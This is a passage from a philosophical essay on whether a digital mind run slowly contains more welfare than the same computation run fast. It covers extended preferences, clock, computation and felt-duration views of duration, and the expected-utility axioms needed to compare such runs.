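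An observer could also attend only to what the experiences are like. Adler replies that this leaves out part of welfare, because Shakespeare's life goes better than that of a "Fakespeare" who has the same experiences but writes junk plays. Another difficulty is that an observer who perfectly imagined two runs differing only in speed, step by step, would imagine the same thing twice. She would have no more information for comparing them than the mind has while it runs.

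Even an observer who could imagine being anyone might rank lives for reasons unrelated to welfare. Adler describes one who would rather be a punished wrongdoer than an unpunished one, because he thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment. Similarly, someone who thinks long runs waste electricity might rank an hour-long run above a longer one.

Adler's remedy is to replace empathy with sympathy. Instead of imagining that she *is* Cleopatra, the observer asks what she would want for Cleopatra if she cared about nobody else. This works when both outcomes concern the same person but fails when they concern two people, because nobody can care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. In those cases, Adler asks the observer to judge directly which of the two is better off. How the observer should compare runs therefore depends on identity. She can rank the hour and the thirty years out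 of concern for one mind if that mind would live either of them, but if the two runs would create different individuals, she has to judge their welfare directly.

Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief, not a preference, so a theory meant to derive welfare from preferences can't use it. They think that extended preferences make sense without this change. Their model is a case from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a supermarket is spilling sugar and only later realises that he is the one spilling it. He learns where he is in the world, and preferences can have the same kind of content. Makena can prefer being Laurence and eating fish to some other life without believing that Makena could be Laurence. She can also have this preference while knowing who she is, just as a sick person can prefer being well while knowing that she will stay sick.

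On their account, an observer can coherently prefer being the mind in one run to being the mind in another. Greaves and Lederman still doubt that such preferences can rescue the preference theory, because people like Olga and Neil disagree. If outsiders' rankings count, the theory may contradict what people prefer for their own lives. If one life is better than another only when no fully informed and rational person prefers the reverse, a single dissenter can make two lives incomparable. For example, if observers' ratios run from 5 to 500, they all agree that prospect B is better when p is below 5/6 and that A is better when p is above 500/501, but no ranking follows for probabilities in between. The theory could require rational people to prefer exactly what is better, but then preferences would depend on betterness, when they were supposed to be its basis.

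Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that comparisons of welfare between people need a basis other than information about preferences alone. This fits the idea that the prospects are equally good whether or not anyone is indifferent between them. On that view it doesn't matter that the running mind can't detect its speed or that observers disagree, since they could all be wrong. But we can't observe the value of p directly, so we still need somebody's estimate, which is only evidence of that value.

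### The charge of circularity

Suppose a judge is indifferent between prospects A and B at p = 10/11. If she is indifferent because she has already judged how much welfare the runs contain, we have only translated that judgement into odds. If her indifference instead *makes* it true that R is 10, welfare depends on attitudes that may be whims. An engineer could then raise R by editing a digital mind to want its runs to last long by the outside clock, without changing any of its experiences.

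Combining the two readings doesn't help. Greaves and Lederman consider someone who holds both that preferring one thing to another is just believing it is better, and that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. An outcome's being better for Bethan would then consist in her believing that it is better for her. They allow that being cool may consist in people thinking you are cool, but they say that goodness must involve more than someone's belief that a thing is good.

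Preference theorists usually answer the worry about whims by counting only preferences that are rational, well informed and concerned with the person's own life. As Greaves and Lederman note, they can't also exclude a preference because it is mistaken about welfare, since that would rely on some other theory of welfare. So if the edited mind knows all the facts and still wants to last for decades by the outside clock, a preference theorist probably has to accept that a slow run is better for it. That conclusion may be tolerable when the wish is deep and lasting, but a hedonist will see no reason to accept it.

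A better answer to the complaint that nothing new gets measured is that few judges start with a value of R. They have scattered and often vague judgements, which mixed prospects can make precise. Someone may feel that the one-second torture in the blog post is less bad than the hour-long one without being able to say by how much. We can ask her to compare the certainty of the one-second torture with a gamble between the hour-long torture and a neutral run. If she finds them equally bad when the chance of the hour-long torture is 60%, the one-second torture is 0.6 times as bad as the hour-long one, at least if we may read utilities as amounts of welfare.

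The same questions can expose a conflict in her judgements. She may also think that doubling the clock time of any torture, while keeping the steps the same, leaves it exactly as bad. Twelve doublings turn one second into 4,096 seconds, which is more than an hour, so she can't consistently hold this view and also think that the hour is worse than the second. She learns that she must give up one of these judgements, but nobody has measured her welfare or anyone else's.

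### Evidence for the judgements

Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, ask what could support welfare comparisons between beings made of different materials, such as humans and AI systems. They start with animals. Suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be is at −0.09, while an ant that is 50% as badly off as it can be is at −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, but we can say so only because we have put both ranges on one scale.

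To estimate such ranges, researchers need observable stand-ins for experience. Fischer and Sebo say that these stand-ins are justified only if the animals' welfare states have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. Silicon-based minds may not resemble us in these ways.

Two runs of one program are much more alike than an elephant and an ant. A commenter on the forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that if we can compare experiences within one brain, we can also compare them between two identical brains, and perhaps, through small changes, between slightly different ones. But the commenter doubts that there is always a fact about *how much* more intense one experience is than another. The post's author replies that the same brain in a different body or environment might not feel the same pain.

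Similarity doesn't settle how to account for speed. Fischer and Sebo mention one proxy, information-processing power, without endorsing it. The idea is that minds with more of it may have more intense experiences. A run at a thousand times the speed processes a thousand times as much information per second but the same amount per step. If we measure by the step, the fast run's experiences are no more intense. If we measure by the second and intensity rises in proportion, they are a thousand times as intense but last a thousandth as long, so the total is the same as in the slow run. If we measure intensity by the step but duration by the clock, the slow run's total is a thousand times as large.

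Fischer and Sebo think AI systems may one day be able to describe their experiences, which ants can't do. They find scepticism about such testimony reasonable for now, but expect that the testimony could deserve some weight if research on AI safety and interpretability goes well. A mind could then tell us whether it grew bored in its twentieth year, which would help us assess runs with more steps, but not the effect of speed, because even a perfectly honest mind gives the same answers at any speed.

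They are cautiously optimistic overall. People once doubted that we could compare welfare between humans, and later between species, but researchers found methods good enough for some purposes. Some theories of welfare also make the comparisons easier, because desires or objective goods may be easier to observe than feelings. And a rough comparison is often enough, as when a firefighter has to choose between saving an elephant and saving an ant. An operator who can improve either an hour-long run or a thirty-year run, each equally likely to happen, needs to know only whether R is above 1. She may have good evidence that it is if the thirty-year run has far more steps, but philosophers dispute whether it is if that run has the same steps at a lower speed.

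## Does a slower run contain more welfare than a faster one?

Two programs each simulate a whole life and its surroundings. One life is good for the mind at every moment, and the other is neutral throughout. An operator can run either program in an hour on fast hardware or in forty years (350,640 hours) on slow hardware. As in Simone's case, speed changes neither the steps a program goes through nor how the life feels from the inside.

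On what we can call the *clock view*, a good moment contributes welfare in proportion to how long it lasts by a clock beside the computer. The slow good life then contains 350,640 times as much welfare as the fast one, and the neutral lives contain none, so R is 350,640. Prospects A and B are equally good only if p is 350,640/350,641, or about 0.999997. On the *computation view*, the same steps produce the same welfare at any speed, so R is 1 and p is 1/2. On the *felt-duration view*, a good moment contributes welfare in proportion to how long it seems to last. The fast and slow lives seem equally long to the minds that live them, so R and p are the same as on the computation view. All these figures assume that the welfare of a run is the sum of the welfare of its moments, and that utilities measure the welfare of a run.

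We can separate the views without such an extreme probability, because they already differ when the operator halves the speed, so that an hour-long life takes two hours.

| | Half speed: R | Half speed: p | 40 years against 1 hour: R | 40 years against 1 hour: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock view | 2 | 2/3 | 350,640 | about 0.999997 |
| Computation view | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Felt-duration view | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

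A judge can therefore ask the easier question of whether a 2-in-3 chance of improving the one-hour life is worth only as much as a 1-in-3 chance of improving the same life when it takes two hours.

A run's length has to be measured by a clock beside the computer because, under relativity, clocks elsewhere can record a different length for the same run. Mogensen points out that a pain still has an objective duration, since all observers agree on how much time a clock travelling with the sufferer would record.

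### Why speed might make no difference

Shulman and Bostrom consider a digital mind that lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. They think subjective years are the right measure of how much well-being it gains from a longer life. On their account, a mind can get more life by buying faster hardware, with returns nearly proportional to spending until speeds approach the limits of technology. Their phrase "subjective time" could mean the number of steps or felt duration, and Mogensen takes it to mean felt duration.

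If the clock view is right, faster hardware doesn't increase welfare. A year of steady pleasure contains the same amount whether the mind lives one simulated life in that year or thousands. When the number of steps is fixed, a faster run contains less pleasure or suffering, because it takes less time. An operator could make a good life 350,640 times better just by running it that many times slower, and could make a miserable life almost harmless by speeding it up.

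Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, describes a choice that seems to count against the clock view. You have to go through an hour of constant pain. In one version, someone doubles the speed of all your neural processing just before it starts, so the hour is subjectively like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks it is common sense to choose the hour without the speedup. On the clock view, the pain itself gives you no reason to prefer either hour.

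*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, extends the thought to a whole life. You wake up in an arcade as somebody removes your headset, and you remember that your life so far was a game. It took only a few minutes because the machine ran your brain very fast. The people around you dismiss all your joys and sorrows because none of them lasted long. On the clock view their reaction is reasonable, because a few minutes of an ordinary game that felt equally good on average would have been just as good for you, but few of us could accept that about our own lives.

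The thesis admits that it is hard to say why supporters of the clock view are wrong. Suppose another game lasts a few minutes and gives you false memories of having lived for decades. Afterwards, you remember the same things as you would after the accelerated game, but nobody thinks that false memories turn minutes into decades. The events you remember from the accelerated game really happened to you, but supporters of the clock view accept this and dispute only how much each moment counts.

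Lee's pain and the arcade game compare different numbers of steps in the same clock time, whereas our two runs take different amounts of clock time to complete the same steps. The two cases are still relevant to our runs, because if an hour at double speed counts as two hours, a life run at double speed loses no welfare by taking half as long.

Mogensen grants that if all of Simone's simulated lives are equally good as far as experience goes, felt duration plausibly explains why, but he denies that we have good reason to think they are. He also argues that felt duration looks unimportant once we know what it is.

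### What felt duration might be

Most of us have only a weak grasp of what it is for time to *feel* long, as distinct from believing that it was long. Mogensen therefore thinks we shouldn't trust intuitions about how much felt duration matters until we have a theory of it. He examines two theories he finds attractive.

According to Arstila and Phillips, felt duration depends on how fast a person thinks relative to the events she perceives. Mogensen calls this the cognitivist theory. It fits what people report about emergencies. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Most people in such situations also report thinking faster, which on this theory would make outside events seem slow.

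Mogensen doesn't see why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts run fast relative to the world. Fast thinking might make the pain worse indirectly, for example by leading her to expect the worst. But then it probably makes the pain more intense, and the question is how duration matters when intensity stays the same.

A critic may reply that a description of neurons firing also makes pain seem unimportant, though nobody concludes that it is. Mogensen answers that neuroscience describes pain from the outside, whereas the cognitivist theory uses concepts that we get from introspection. If felt duration seems unimportant even when described in those concepts, unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the reason.

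*The Subject in Subjective Time* defends the cognitivist theory and argues that Mogensen dismisses it too quickly. If we sped up a person's thoughts one kind at a time, her mind would at first merely race. At some point the world around her would seem to go into slow motion, and it would be natural to say that we had sped up *her*, not just some of her thoughts. The paper suggests that changing the thoughts that produce this shift changes how much well-being happens to a given amount of the person. This weakens Mogensen's appeal to intuition, because when we imagine faster thinking we probably picture a racing mind. But an "amount of a person" is at least as obscure as felt duration.

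On the cognitivist theory, felt duration is the same in both runs. The simulated surroundings change speed along with the mind, so its thoughts are no faster relative to events in one run than in the other. Mogensen raises the problem that there may be no common unit for amounts of mental activity in very different minds, such as those of different species. Asking which has more would then be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem doesn't arise here, because two runs of one program contain the same mental activity whatever unit we use.

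On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film. Some experiments suggest this. People watching a spinning disk under constant light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films because the camera records only at intervals. Merino-Rajme, who defends the theory, holds that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer when our experience of it has more frames.

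One possible explanation of why a pain with more frames would be worse is that a frame of pain is the basic unit of pain. Mogensen objects that there could be minds whose experience is continuous. If we count an unbroken stretch of pain in such a mind as a single frame, eight hours of pain are no worse than one second. Saying that the stretch has infinitely many frames, or no number of them, doesn't solve the problem either.

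Finer frames might let a mind feel brief peaks of pain that coarser frames would average out, though the idea that coarse frames average pain is, as Mogensen says, pure conjecture. Suppose that the badness of a pain grows with the square of its intensity. Two moments at intensities 8 and 2 then have a combined badness of 68, while two moments at the average intensity of 5 have a combined badness of 50. A steady pain has no peaks, so averaging would not change its badness. Our two runs have the same frames, so this effect couldn't make their welfare differ.

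A more general explanation supposes that we are unconscious between frames. Let each burst of conscious pain last x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. If the bursts keep their length when they become more frequent, they fill more of each minute, and the pain is worse. But they can't fill more than the whole minute, so speeding up the frames can multiply the badness of a minute of pain by at most 1 + y/x, which is 2 when bursts and gaps are equally long.

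Mogensen regards this too as speculative. The experiments suggest that the *content* of experience changes in jumps, which can happen without gaps in experience, and the bursts might get shorter as they became more frequent. He also notes that the explanation still depends on clock time, since the faster pain is worse only because it fills more of the minute.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on R for our runs. Suppose that the forty-year life goes at the pace of a human brain, with conscious bursts of length x separated by gaps of length y, so that the bursts fill a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. In the hour-long run, the bursts can fill at most the whole hour, so the slow life contains at least 350,640/(1 + y/x) times as much conscious time as the fast one. If bursts and gaps are equally long, R is at least 175,320. For R to be 1, the gaps would have to be at least 350,639 times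 as long as the bursts, and a person who lived for forty years would be conscious for no more than an hour.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* credits Michael St. Jules with a way to avoid the limit. If frames take no time, any number of them fits into an hour, and we have to count them instead of adding up their lengths. Our two runs have the same number of frames, so R would be 1. The thesis describes instantaneous frames as unlikely.

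It also has a more basic objection to the frame theory. Suppose a person's frames come faster while her brain handles a conversation at its usual pace. If the extra frames sped up her experience, she would experience the end of the conversation before it happened. So extra frames alone can only make experience more detailed. Experience speeds up only if the mental processes behind it do, and that brings the question back to the speed of thought.

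### Lives that nobody could tell apart

A supporter of R = 1 does not need a theory of felt duration. She can argue that Simone cannot tell from the inside how fast her simulation is running, and that experiences nobody could tell apart are equally good or bad.

Mogensen asks what "could not tell apart" means here. One minute of pain, accompanied by false memories of five earlier minutes of pain, may end exactly as six minutes of pain would. The single minute is clearly less bad, and during the first five minutes it would be easy to tell which experience one was having. So we have to compare experiences at corresponding times, and we need a rule for which times correspond. If we go by the clock, the fast and slow lives are easy to tell apart, because after half an hour the fast life is half over and the slow one has barely begun. If we pair the times at which the same thing happens in the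 simulation, nobody could tell the lives apart, but that pairing assumes that clock time doesn't matter.

Mogensen has a counterexample to the proposal that two runs contain equal welfare if the subject could never tell paired times apart under *some* one-to-one pairing. This proposal would let us avoid choosing a rule for pairing times. In the counterexample, a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In another version, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every time between 0 and 1 with exactly one time between 0 and 2, and the experience is the same at every pair. The two pains therefore count as indistinguishable under the proposed test, but the two-second pain is worse.

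Lee draws a different lesson from the same mathematics. He pairs each time t in a five-minute pain with the time 3t in an equally intense fifteen-minute pain. Lee believes that experience is a series of very brief "atoms". Within each atom, events seem to last some amount of time, but the series has no felt duration of its own. If clock time makes no difference to what an experience is like, nothing in the experience itself makes the longer pain longer. That leaves only the sufferer's later impression of its length, which is a poor measure of badness, since you would hardly dread the pain less if you knew that somebody would alter this impression afterwards. Lee accepts the conclusion and allows that our ordinary preferences about amounts of pain may have no foundation. If so, there may be no correct value of R for runs at different speeds.

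Mogensen's counterexample applies less well to a program, because a program has a finite number of steps. Suppose the one-second pain has 1,000 steps and the two-second pain has 2,000. The computation view then also implies that the longer pain is worse. A test that pairs steps instead of times distinguishes the two pains, because 1,000 steps can't be paired one-to-one with 2,000. The same test still matches every step of our fast life with a step of the slow one. Now suppose both pains have 1,000 steps. A supporter of the computation view will deny that the two-second pain is worse, and may suspect that we think otherwise because we are picturing more steps.

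Mogensen could reply that pairing steps assumes that steps are what matter, just as pairing times by the clock assumes that clock time matters. That reply seems right. His example removes one argument for R = 1 without giving an argument for R = 350,640.

### The same computation

Another argument comes from the nature of computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, passes from one configuration to the next by fixed rules. The model specifies the order of the configurations but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, it seems that how long the hardware takes can't affect the mind or its welfare.

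Mogensen thinks this argument rests on a gap in the model rather than a fact about minds. Critics of computational theories have long complained that Turing machines leave out the fact that thinking happens in real time. Defenders usually respond by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. A railway map likewise shows the order of the stations without any times, but it doesn't follow that passengers don't care how long the journey takes.

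One reply doesn't appeal to computation. Imagine two physically identical brains that go through the same events, except that everything happens twice as fast in one of them. Many people would find it hard to believe that the slow brain's pleasures are worth twice as much. This judgement doesn't depend on any theory of computation, but supporters of the clock view deny it. If we defend it by noting that the same events occur in the same order, Mogensen's objection applies again, because an ordered list of events, like a Turing machine, doesn't specify how long anything takes.

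We might then ask what such a list fails to explain about experience, other than that experience takes time. Mogensen thinks this omission alone makes the list incomplete. It doesn't follow that the missing time matters to welfare, and he concludes only that the argument from computation fails.

One argument that slowing a run does add welfare uses a toy model. Suppose time itself comes in tiny units and a mind is in one state during each unit. Write 0 for an unconscious state with no welfare and 1 for a conscious state with one unit of welfare. The run 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total of 2. At half speed each state lasts for two units of time, so the run becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with a total of 4. This agrees with the clock view, but only because the model counts a state once for every unit of time it lasts. The model therefore assumes that holding a state for longer adds welfare, which is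 the point in dispute.

The model also gives inconsistent results when runs are sped up. It represents double speed by merging neighbouring states and adding their welfare, so 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, and the total is still 2. Speeding a run up therefore leaves its total welfare unchanged, whereas slowing it to half speed doubles the total. If an operator slows the original run to half speed and then doubles the speed again, the result is 0, 2, 0, 2, with a total of 4, even though the run is back at its original speed. To avoid this, we could divide the original welfare among repeated states, which makes R equal to 1, or average the welfare of merged states instead of adding it, which makes R equal to 2. The model gives no reason to prefer either repair.

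### Pausing a run

Suppose that an operator stops the hour-long run halfway through, leaves the computer idle for forty years with the program's state in memory, and then lets the run finish. The mind goes through the same steps as in an uninterrupted run and doesn't notice the pause, so its welfare is the same on both the computation view and the felt-duration view. On the clock view, only the time that experience fills should count. If the mind is unconscious during the pause, that time is still one hour, even though forty years and an hour pass between start and finish. R is then 1 on all three views.

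If the program has 3.6 million steps, the operator could replace the single forty-year break with a break of just under six minutes after every step. The computer would spend as long working and as long idle as before, but the result would look very much like our slow run. Similarly, lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between operations and hardly changes how quickly signals cross the chip. If a mind has no experience during these waits, the forty-year run contains only an hour of experience, and R is 1 even on the clock view.

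To get R = 350,640, a supporter of the clock view must claim that experience continues through the waits. Each experience may last until the next one replaces it. Mogensen suggests that human consciousness might work like this, and compares it to a liquid crystal screen that holds an image until the next refresh. But the computer also holds the program's state throughout the single forty-year pause. If holding a state is enough for experience, a mind paused during a toothache would feel it for the full forty years.

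She could say instead that an experience outlasts its step only briefly. Suppose each step supports at most one second of experience. The slow run then contains 3.6 million seconds of experience, or 1,000 hours, so R is 1,000 and p is about 0.999. Any such limit seems arbitrary unless it comes from a theory of consciousness.

However, a slow run need not contain pauses. A brain whose signals all travel at half speed is never idle, and a slow computer may be busy the whole time because it needs many small operations for each step. The argument from pauses doesn't apply to these cases. A supporter of the clock view may therefore have to accept that two forty-year runs with the same steps can differ enormously in welfare, depending on how the engineers slowed the hardware. This view is consistent, but it means we can't calculate R from the running time alone.

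### Putting the views into a mixed prospect

In a 2023 version of his paper, Mogensen calls the clock view the natural alternative to felt duration and more plausible than it may first appear, but he offers no positive argument for it. He also gives some credence to the idea that neither subjective nor objective duration matters fundamentally. In that case, a longer pain would be worse for reasons that have nothing essential to do with time or the experience of time.

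The same question arises for theories on which welfare depends on more than pleasure and pain. Mogensen cites Dorsey, who gives more weight to desires that a person has held for longer. If a digital mind wants something throughout its life and gets it, on this view we still have to ask whether it held that desire for an hour or for forty years.

Each view implies a definite p, but a judge's own p may match none of them. If she thinks the slow life "somewhat better" and puts p at 0.9, then R is 9, and slowing a life down by a factor of 350,640 makes it only nine times as good, which neither the clock view nor the computation view implies. She might have a theory on which experience briefly outlasts each step, or she might have chosen a compromise because she can't decide which view is right.

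Averaging the two views gives different answers depending on which life she uses to set the scale. Suppose she is 90% confident that R is 1 and 10% confident that it is 350,640. If she sets the gain from neutral to good in the fast life at 1, the expected gain in the slow life is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 350,640, or about 35,065, and p is about 0.99997. If she instead sets the gain in the *slow* life at 1, the gain in the fast life is either 1 or 1/350,640, with an expected value of about 0.9, so the ratio is only about 1.1 and p is about 0.53. The answers differ because the first calculation assumes that the fast life is worth the same on both views, while the second assumes that the slow life is, and neither view gives her a reason to choose one assumption over the other.

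Testing a judge for consistency doesn't help her choose between the two views, because both are consistent. For example, if an excellent slow life is twice as far above neutral as the good one, the ratio doubles on either view, as it should. Asking the mind doesn't settle the matter either, because it gives the same answers at both speeds. If the judge finds the prospects equally good at p = 2/3 when the operator halves the speed, she weighs the two lives as the clock view does, but that gives us no new reason to think she is right.

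## Which axioms of expected utility must hold across both kinds of run?

The formula R = p/(1 − p) relies on a single utility function for all four runs in prospects A and B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides one if the ranking of prospects meets four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states these axioms for preferences, but the table below applies them to a ranking by what is better for the mind. The last column gives the effect on R when an axiom fails.

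| Axiom | What it requires | What happens to R without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Not unique: we may only be able to confine it to a range |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Not unique: different comparisons can give different values |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | May not exist as a finite, positive number |
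| Independence | If X is at least as good as Y, then a chance of X is at least as good as the same chance of Y, whatever happens otherwise, provided it is the same in both | May exist and be unique, but p/(1 − p) is the wrong way to read it |

The theorem applies to a set of prospects only if the set also contains every gamble between its members. The prospects that involve only hour-long runs form such a set, and so do the prospects that involve only thirty-year runs. Their union does not, because it lacks gambles such as a coin toss between a good hour and a good thirty years. The axioms therefore have to hold on the larger set that includes all the mixed prospects.

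The axioms can easily hold for runs of each length separately but fail when the two lengths are considered together. Suppose a mind's run lasts either an hour or thirty years, and is either neutral or good. Anyone who thinks a higher chance of a good hour is better satisfies all four axioms for the hour-long runs, and the same goes for the thirty-year runs. She may still have no view about how the two lengths compare, refuse to trade any chance of one for the other, or weigh risks in a way that violates expected utility theory.

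### When neither prospect is better

Suppose a judge thinks that B is better when p is below 0.6, that A is better when p is above 0.9, and that neither is better from 0.6 to 0.9. That range is a gap in her ranking, not a series of ties. If A and B were equally good at 0.7, then A would be better at 0.71, because the good hour in A would be more likely and the good thirty years in B less likely. But she finds neither better at 0.71. Her judgments therefore show only that R lies between 0.6/0.4 and 0.9/0.1, or between 1.5 and 9.

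A ranking can reasonably have such a gap, because we want the judge's considered view of which prospect is better for the mind, and she may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A ranking that only recorded choices would have no gaps, because a judge who has to choose will choose something. Many decision theorists require only that someone could fill the gaps in a ranking without breaking the other axioms. Here each value of R between 1.5 and 9 is one way to fill them.

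*Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) shows how to compare some prospects despite gaps like this. It represents an incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions instead of one. One prospect is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. In an application to two people, each person has a complete ranking of gambles over their own circumstances, but the weight of one person's utility relative to the other's is confined to an interval. We can replace the two people with an hour-long run and a thirty-year run. A change that improves both runs is then an improvement overall. If it improves one and worsens the other, it is an overall improvement only when the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss at both ends of the interval.

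For example, suppose a coin toss will decide between an hour and thirty years. The operator can raise the hour from neutral to good, or raise the thirty years only part of the way. Raising the thirty years by 80% of the gap is worth 0.8 × R times as much as improving the hour. That is at least 1.2 times as much, so raising the thirty years is better at every ratio in the range. Raising them by 5% of the gap is worth at most 0.45 times as much, so improving the hour is better. Raising them by half the gap is worth between 0.75 and 4.5 times as much, so the two options can't be ranked. They can be ranked whenever the fraction of the gap is above two thirds or below one ninth.

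An earlier paper, *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2009), argues that crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. Pivato also distinguishes two readings of the gaps in the ranking. On the first, a complete ranking exists but we know only part of it, so R has a true value and better evidence could narrow the range. On the second, there is no fact about which of two prospects is better unless the difference is stark, so no amount of evidence would narrow the range of 1.5 to 9 to a single number. Until more evidence arrives, the operator's position is the same on both readings.

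A cautious rule, such as picking the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, doesn't break the deadlock, because its result depends on the unit. Suppose we can either improve the hour fully or improve the thirty years by half the gap, each with a one-half chance of mattering. In units of the hour's gain, improving the hour is worth 0.5 and improving the thirty years is worth at least 0.375, so the rule selects the hour. In units of the thirty years' gain, improving the thirty years is worth 0.25 and improving the hour may be worth as little as 0.06, so the rule selects the thirty years.

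### Rankings that go round in a circle

Three prospects all give a neutral thirty years if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the first gives an excellent hour, the second a good day, and the third a faintly pleasant thirty years. A judge may rank the good day above the excellent hour because it lasts much longer and is nearly as pleasant. She may rank the faintly pleasant thirty years above the good day for a similar reason. But when she compares the faintly pleasant thirty years directly with the excellent hour, she notices the difference in quality most and prefers the hour, so her ranking is cyclic.

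If she ranks three runs in a circle, each better than the next, no utility function fits her ranking, because three numbers can't each be higher than the next all the way round. She can still find a p at which A and B are equally good, and we can still calculate p/(1 − p). But comparing A and B through a chain of intermediate runs may give a different ratio, even if she has made no mistake we could correct.

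The best-known argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose a mind with this circle of preferences starts with the excellent-hour prospect. It would swap that prospect for the good-day one, and the good-day one for the thirty-year one. It would then accept a small loss, perhaps a moment of discomfort, to swap the thirty-year prospect for the excellent-hour one. It would end up with the prospect it started with and be worse off by that loss.

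That argument concerns preferences, whereas R depends on which prospects are better for the mind. Broome has an argument that applies to betterness directly. He thinks that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, and that how good a fully described option is can't depend on what we compare it with. The philosopher Larry Temkin disagrees because he thinks different features may matter in different comparisons. If he is right about runs of different lengths, measuring R through intermediate runs could fail even if no errors accumulated.

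### When no chance is small enough

A judge might compare prospects by their chance of a good thirty years, and use the chance of a good hour only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence, even for mixed prospects. It also satisfies continuity within each length of run. But she ranks B above A at every p below 1, because B gives some chance of a good thirty years and A gives none. At p = 1 both prospects are certain to give an hour, and she ranks A higher. No value of p makes them equally good to her, and R is larger than any number.

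Roger Crisp's best-known thought experiment, which BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces from his 1997 book on Mill, favors the shorter life. An angel offers a soul in heaven a life on Earth as either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it will live as long as the soul likes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Jeremy Bentham's hedonism implies that the oyster's life would be better if it were long enough, yet many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Others accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

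If one program could realise either life, the popular choice would not by itself leave R without a value. Suppose Haydn's life scores 100, while longer and longer oyster lives approach a score of 1 without reaching it. Then no oyster life matches Haydn's, but a 0.1% chance of Haydn's life, with a neutral oyster life otherwise, scores only 0.1 and is worse than a long, pleasant oyster life for certain. To violate continuity, the soul would have to prefer every chance of Haydn's life, however small, to the pleasant oyster life. Improving Haydn's life would then matter more than improving the oyster's whenever Haydn's life had any chance of happening, and R would be smaller than every positive number.

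Many people who choose Haydn would probably hesitate over a one-in-a-trillion chance of being him. The usual defence of continuity relies on such cases. Most of us think no chance of death is worth $10, but we would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill we had dropped, despite the tiny chance of being hit by a car. We seem to accept the trade when the probability is small enough.

In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson gives a similar example with a £5 note, but points out that people's willingness to take such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational, and that the danger may not cross their minds. Continuity also doesn't follow from the fact that welfare increases smoothly with length. Stefánsson notes that someone can care about a smoothly varying quantity, such as lifetime income, when there is no risk, and still violate continuity when comparing gambles.

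His own argument for continuity starts with the possible outcomes ranked from worst to best, with only a slight difference between neighbours. He assumes that each outcome is as good as some gamble between the one just above it and the one just below it. He also assumes that if the bad outcome in a gamble gets one step worse, a higher chance of the good outcome can make up for it, and that if the good outcome gets one step better, a lower chance of it can offset the improvement. By repeating these trades, we can turn a gamble between neighbours into an equally good gamble between outcomes as far apart as we like, and full continuity follows.

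We can imagine a long series of lives between the oyster's and Haydn's, each slightly richer than the one before. Someone who refuses every trade between the ends of the series must either refuse one between lives that are almost alike or deny that a higher chance can compensate for some tiny loss. Stefánsson describes a consistent way to do this by setting a threshold, possibly a vague one, below which outcomes count as catastrophic and the trades stop. Such a threshold is more plausible when the bad outcome is extinction than when it is a slightly less interesting life.

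Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that even Mill can allow such trades. Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures is the usual reason for preferring Haydn's life however long the alternative, but on Saunders's reading the quality and quantity of pleasure trade off against each other, as they do with wine.

Continuity can also fail in practice when people ignore very small chances. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses the proposal that we should ignore them in practical decisions. Suppose that improving thirty years is worth 262,980 times as much as improving an hour, but the judge ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000. As p rises, she ranks B above A until the chance of a long run falls below that threshold, and then she switches to A without ever finding them equally good. Someone who mistook the switch for a tie would put R at about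 100,000. Comparing runs of intermediate length would avoid this error.

### Risk-weighted utility

In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people violate independence. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 66% chance of $2,400, common to both options, has become a 66% chance of nothing. Under independence, what the options have in common should not affect which one people prefer.

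One can respond by calling these preferences irrational, by redescribing the outcomes so that the preferences fit expected utility theory, or by giving up the theory (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Risk and Rationality*). The philosopher Lara Buchak gives up the theory and adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities, the weight a person gives to what happens in the better and worse cases (*Precis of Risk and Rationality*, 2017).

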